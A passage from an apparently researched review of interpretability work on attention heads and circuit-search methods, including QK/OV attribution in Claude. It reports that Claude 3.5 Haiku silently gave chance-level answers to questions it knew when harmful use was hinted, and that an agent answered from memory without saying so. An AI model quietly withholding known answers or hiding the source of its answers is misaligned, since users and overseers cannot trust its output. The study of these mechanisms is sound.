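EAP matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Poor estimates can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges end up near the top. The researchers recommend using EAP to discard most edges and running ACDC on the rest. They also caution that hand-made circuits are imperfect and don't exist for behaviours that nobody has studied.

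### Comparing search methods

*MIB*, the benchmark that uses the name task's position and token signals, also compares circuit search methods without requiring a published circuit. Each method builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, scaled so that 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

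$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk$$

CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from the model's behaviour, so lower is better. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. A circuit without negative heads might therefore have a good CPR and a bad CMD. These are CMD scores for selected methods, with a dash where a method was too expensive to run:

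| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Gemma 2 2B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
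| EAP, integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

Ranking whole components does badly partly because including one component counts as including all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen. It was so slow that the researchers used fewer prompts, and it tests each edge alone, so it can miss interactions between edges. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 81% for EAP with integrated gradients on activations.

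A shared task later in 2025 added eight methods from three teams (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. On the name task, this lowered CMD by at most 0.01 compared with EAP using integrated gradients on inputs. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the older method. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen.

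Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which needs only one backward pass and treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity as constants during that pass. Its average CMD on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as EAP's, and its score on the hard science questions was slightly better, at 0.15. They also used RelP to search individual neurons and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's preference for a singular or plural verb. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces another method and reports scores comparable to EAP's.

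Several methods now score so close to zero on the name task that it hardly separates them, though the science questions still do. A good score also doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that besides finding candidate circuits, researchers need a score that favours the better one. According to *CircuitKIT*, changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

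### How much the circuits vary

If a search finds the mechanism behind a behaviour, repeating the search on similar prompts should give a similar circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this with EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

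Circuits found from 100 random resamples of the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, had an average overlap of only 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. Part of the variation comes from the model itself, since even exact patching effects in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean for a typical edge. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

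The search settings mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues searched the instruction-tuned Llama model twice for the later-year circuit, using the same method. One search summed the edge scores and patched in average activations, while the other took the median score and patched in activations from the corrupted prompts. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges. They shared three edges, for an overlap of 0.086 out of a possible 0.36 given their sizes. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

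On the name task, the outputs of the circuits they found differed from this model's on about 70% of prompts or more, so the variation there is partly among bad circuits. The index also weights every edge equally, so changes in minor edges could hide a stable core. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

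### Agents that explain circuits

A search returns a list of heads, MLP layers and edges, but someone still has to work out what each one does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) tested whether an AI agent can do this. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a known circuit and tools for reading attention patterns, patching activations and converting internal states into token predictions. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

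The agent's explanations often matched those of the human researchers on six published circuit analyses. But a single request to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results did about as well, so letting the agent design experiments brought no consistent gain by this measure.

A more basic flaw in the comparison was that Claude could already recall the name-picking circuit. When the researchers asked about the circuit without providing any data, Claude listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles, and got all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads right. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled the circuit. A correct answer on a famous circuit may therefore reflect the training data rather than the experiments. This was easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms.

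To test how much the agent relied on its experimental results, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent used the evidence. Its accuracy with less noise could come from memory or from patterns that were still visible.

Published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. As an alternative test, the researchers swapped the QK or OV circuits of two heads, which should hardly change the model's predictions if the heads do the same job. In four of the five tasks they tested this way, groupings of heads that did well on this test also tended to agree with the published ones.

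In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs. They avoided famous circuits, including the one for the name task, because agents might remember them. An agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles and describe what the whole circuit does.

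| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Correct description of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but failed later because of incomplete tests, broken code or unresolved hypotheses. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. The agent based on Claude correctly explained 8 of its 10 components, and the one based on GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. That circuit comes from a published study, so here too the agents may have remembered some of the answers.

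## Attention heads in Claude: explaining attention through features

Circuit searches identify the heads a model uses, and attention patterns show where those heads attend, but neither explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. In some tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions, selecting which token to attend to is most of the computation.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier diagrams of the model's computation held every attention pattern fixed, so they showed that information travelled from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the heads attended to it. To find out why, the researchers broke the attention scores down into features.

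### Features and sparse dictionaries

A *feature* is a direction in a model's internal state that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". Single neurons don't reliably indicate these properties because one neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these extra directions to represent more features. The features then interfere with each other, but only slightly if few are active at once.

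To recover the features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* on many of the model's internal states. It learns a dictionary of directions $v_f$ and rewrites each state $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_f a_f\, v_f + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the dictionary does not capture. Training favours a small error and few active features, so nearly all activations are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

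### Breaking down an attention score

Apart from the scaling factor, a head's attention score is $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the current position and at an earlier one. Kamath and colleagues substitute the dictionary form of both states and multiply out:

$$s = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, a_g\, \left(v_f^T\, W_{QK}\, v_g\right) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

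This decomposition is called *QK attribution*. Each term in the sum is the contribution from a pair of features, $f$ at the current token and $g$ at the earlier token. A negative term lowers the attention score.

Suppose the feature "Aunt" has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 3 at "Sally", and the head's weights match the two directions with a strength of 0.5. This pair then contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0. The table adds the other terms. All the numbers are invented.

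| At the second "Aunt" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" | "First name" at "Sally" | Constant and error at "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Constant and error | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The score for "Sally" is 5.0. If another token scores 2.0, "Sally" gets about 20 times as much attention as that token. Without the feature "name of an aunt or uncle", the score for "Sally" drops to 1.7, and it gets only about three quarters as much attention as the other token.

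*OV attribution* does the same for what the head writes. For a feature $g$ at the attended token and a feature $t$ at the current token in the next layer, the head's contribution to the link between them is

$$A_{qk}\; a_g\, a_t\, \left(v_t^T\, W_{OV}\, v_g\right)$$

With an attention weight of 0.8, activations of 3 and 2, and a match of 0.5, the contribution is their product, 2.4. Comparing this number across heads shows which heads carry a particular piece of information. Kamath and colleagues used a dictionary at every layer so that each link passes through only one layer of heads, because the number of possible paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers.

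Tokens compete for a head's attention, so the head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the score of another name. QK attribution can reveal such effects, but researchers have to look for them by hand.

### Induction and checking in Claude

For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found the two steps of an induction circuit, but with more specific matching than in the toy model. In the first step, heads carried information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". They attended to "Aunt" mainly because "first name" features matched features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the second step, heads at the final "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

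To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally" and left those heads' other inputs unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

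In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the heads combined two matches. The feature "Mary" matched the feature "token after Mary", and the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself, with little interaction between the two pairs. So no single pair of directions can describe what these heads match.

Using QK attribution, the researchers also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from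 incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

### Four heads on ordinary text

These explanations apply to chosen prompts, and a head may do other things on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. Its software displays a head's attention patterns on many texts and uses a dictionary of 10 million features to calculate QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens.

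The first head performs induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The strongest pair in the QK attribution was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV attribution was the same as for ordinary induction, where a line break at the attended position raises the probability of another line break. The head therefore copies literally after an inexact match, which supports, at least for this head, the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed for large models.

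Earlier work had found that the second head, in an early layer, helps calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the two parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

To check that these were distinct jobs, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They also tried different years in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit, so an accurate explanation of individual examples can still miss the general rule.

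The third head helps Claude select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In the examples the researchers examined, the head copied content when earlier layers had marked it as relevant and the model was about to produce something that matched it. The content could be the correct option, a sentiment label or something in a conversation between two people.

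The features involved differed from case to case, but the head responded to them similarly. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for features that then pointed in a similar direction. These also marked relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. When they ran the same test on the line-width head's feature for years, they found only other features for years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad function, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

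The fourth head mostly attends between names of places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head avoids attending between items that belong together. The researchers tested this on 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

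The head's weights explain the preference. The researchers measured cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) after subtracting the average over countries or cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities averaged +0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, their similarity averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere.

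This *same-set suppression* is hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a", so the keys there contained information about the country. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The drop for Zambia fits the explanation, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 means something else also raised the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what this head does with places.

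### Multiple choice in Chinchilla and Claude

Three years earlier, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. The study did not use a dictionary of features. Chinchilla chose the correct letter 68% of the time on a standard exam benchmark, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

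Thirty-two of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers provided 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers patched these 45 components together from a prompt with a different correct letter, they restored most of the model's performance on the second prompt's answer. Patching them one at a time gave less consistent results, and the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspected that later components compensated.

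Value-weighted attention patterns revealed several *correct-letter heads*, which attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option. That letter comes before the option's text, so its position cannot contain information about the text. Further patching showed that content gatherer heads, similar to those in GPT-2 medium, move information from the correct option's text into the correct-letter heads' queries.

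The researchers then asked what these queries and keys represent. They found three directions that preserved the heads' effect, and guessed that they encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the explanation should also work with other labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, patching attention calculated from the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads hardly contributed, though Chinchilla was also bad at this version. The directions therefore seem to represent both an item's place in the list and the particular letters.

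Kamath and colleagues could describe the match in Claude in terms of labelled features. When the context calls for a multiple-choice answer, the last token has features representing this, which match "correct answer" features at the text of the right option. The heads also tend to attend to correct answers in any context, though less strongly. Weakening the "correct answer" feature at the right option and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. These heads attend to the option's text, so they seem closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. How Claude computes the "correct answer" feature is still unclear, because the dictionary's error terms obscured much of the input from other tokens.

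A "correct answer" feature can't be the whole explanation in every model. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that gave the options before the question. With this order, a model can't mark the correct option while processing the options, because the question comes later. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly this way, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. In all three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads contributed to the answer in both orders. This is good evidence that these models have another way to select an answer. But the same head can respond to different information on different prompts, so these models may still use a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first.

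### Why Claude withholds a correct answer

The answer-selection heads also play a part in a safety-related behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level.

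With the statement present, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model still had the information. But the answer-selection heads no longer attended to that option reliably. Testing only the model's answers could not have shown whether the statement had confused the model or made it withhold the answer.

Using QK attribution, the researchers found a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In the heads' queries, this feature interacted negatively with features for harmful content in the keys. In one standard answer-selection head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so it did not suppress correct answers as such.

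Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. Weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on where these heads attend. The other half of the mechanism is less clear, because weakening the "harm detection" feature at the correct option did not consistently restore the answer, though strengthening it at the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary. It covers one behaviour in one model and is not a general test for withheld information.

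### When a head is the wrong unit

The line-width head shows that one head can have several unrelated jobs. Researchers call such a head *polysemantic*, as they do neurons with several meanings. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can keep its jobs separate without superposition because it can write along many directions. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

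Conversely, several heads may share one job, which is called *attention superposition*. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) looked for it with *multi-token transcoders*, which learn features that a weighted combination of a layer's heads moves from one token to another. When the researchers allowed only one head per feature, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked harder to interpret. In another experiment, a dictionary trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, which suggests jobs can also be spread over layers.

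This evidence is indirect, because a more flexible model of a layer may fit better for other reasons. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together.

The answer-selection head may be hard to describe even if it has only one job, because its queries and keys match along many directions at once. The number of independent directions is the *rank* of the match. Most dictionary methods work with features of rank one, which are easier to label. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads cannot approximate every real head well. If so, finding the right units would not by itself make them easy to understand.

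### Splitting up attention layers

Several methods try to replace heads with better units:

| Method | Units | How it treats attention patterns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | Directions in the output | Starts from the result of attention | Cannot explain where heads attend |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features moved by a fixed mix of heads | Combines the model's own patterns | Takes those patterns as given |
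| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Thousands of small heads, few active at once | Learns new patterns | Matching is still high-rank |
| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one pieces of the weight matrices | Splits the model's own query and key weights | Evidence from a very small model |

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained Lorsa to reproduce the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 smaller ones, of which 64 are active per token. Each small head writes along a single direction. About 25% of the new heads were spread over several original heads. One of these performed induction only for the word "you" and was divided almost equally between two of Pythia's induction heads.

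Some units in Llama had very specific functions. For "36+62=", three of them responded to the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

Limiting each unit to a single output direction can also split one job across too many units. Lorsa produced separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, among others. Luger and colleagues argue that copying induction may be easier to understand as one behaviour that writes along many directions. Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and multi-token transcoders have the same problem.

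Splitting the queries and keys has proved harder. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one pairs of query and key features, but could not match the originals well with few active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspected that rank-one pairs were too simple and turned to higher-rank pairs.

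In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights themselves, writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. They try to find pieces such that only a few are needed for any given token and the rest can be removed, in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this, they search during training for the removals that would change the output most. A single piece can span all the heads in a layer.

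In the second layer of a four-layer model, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several others also attended to recent tokens. Braun and colleagues traced this behaviour to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both shared across the heads. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The heads seemed to read largely different parts of the residual stream, so spreading the behaviour across them may let the layer carry more information than a single head could. In most of the heads, the same query piece also combined with another key piece, which was active on punctuation and some common words, to direct attention to earlier punctuation.

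This is more direct evidence of a shared job than a transcoder's better fit, but it may not meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because the main previous-token head is easy to recognise on its own. The model also has only 67 million parameters, and it is still unclear whether the method could separate the three jobs of Claude's line-width head.
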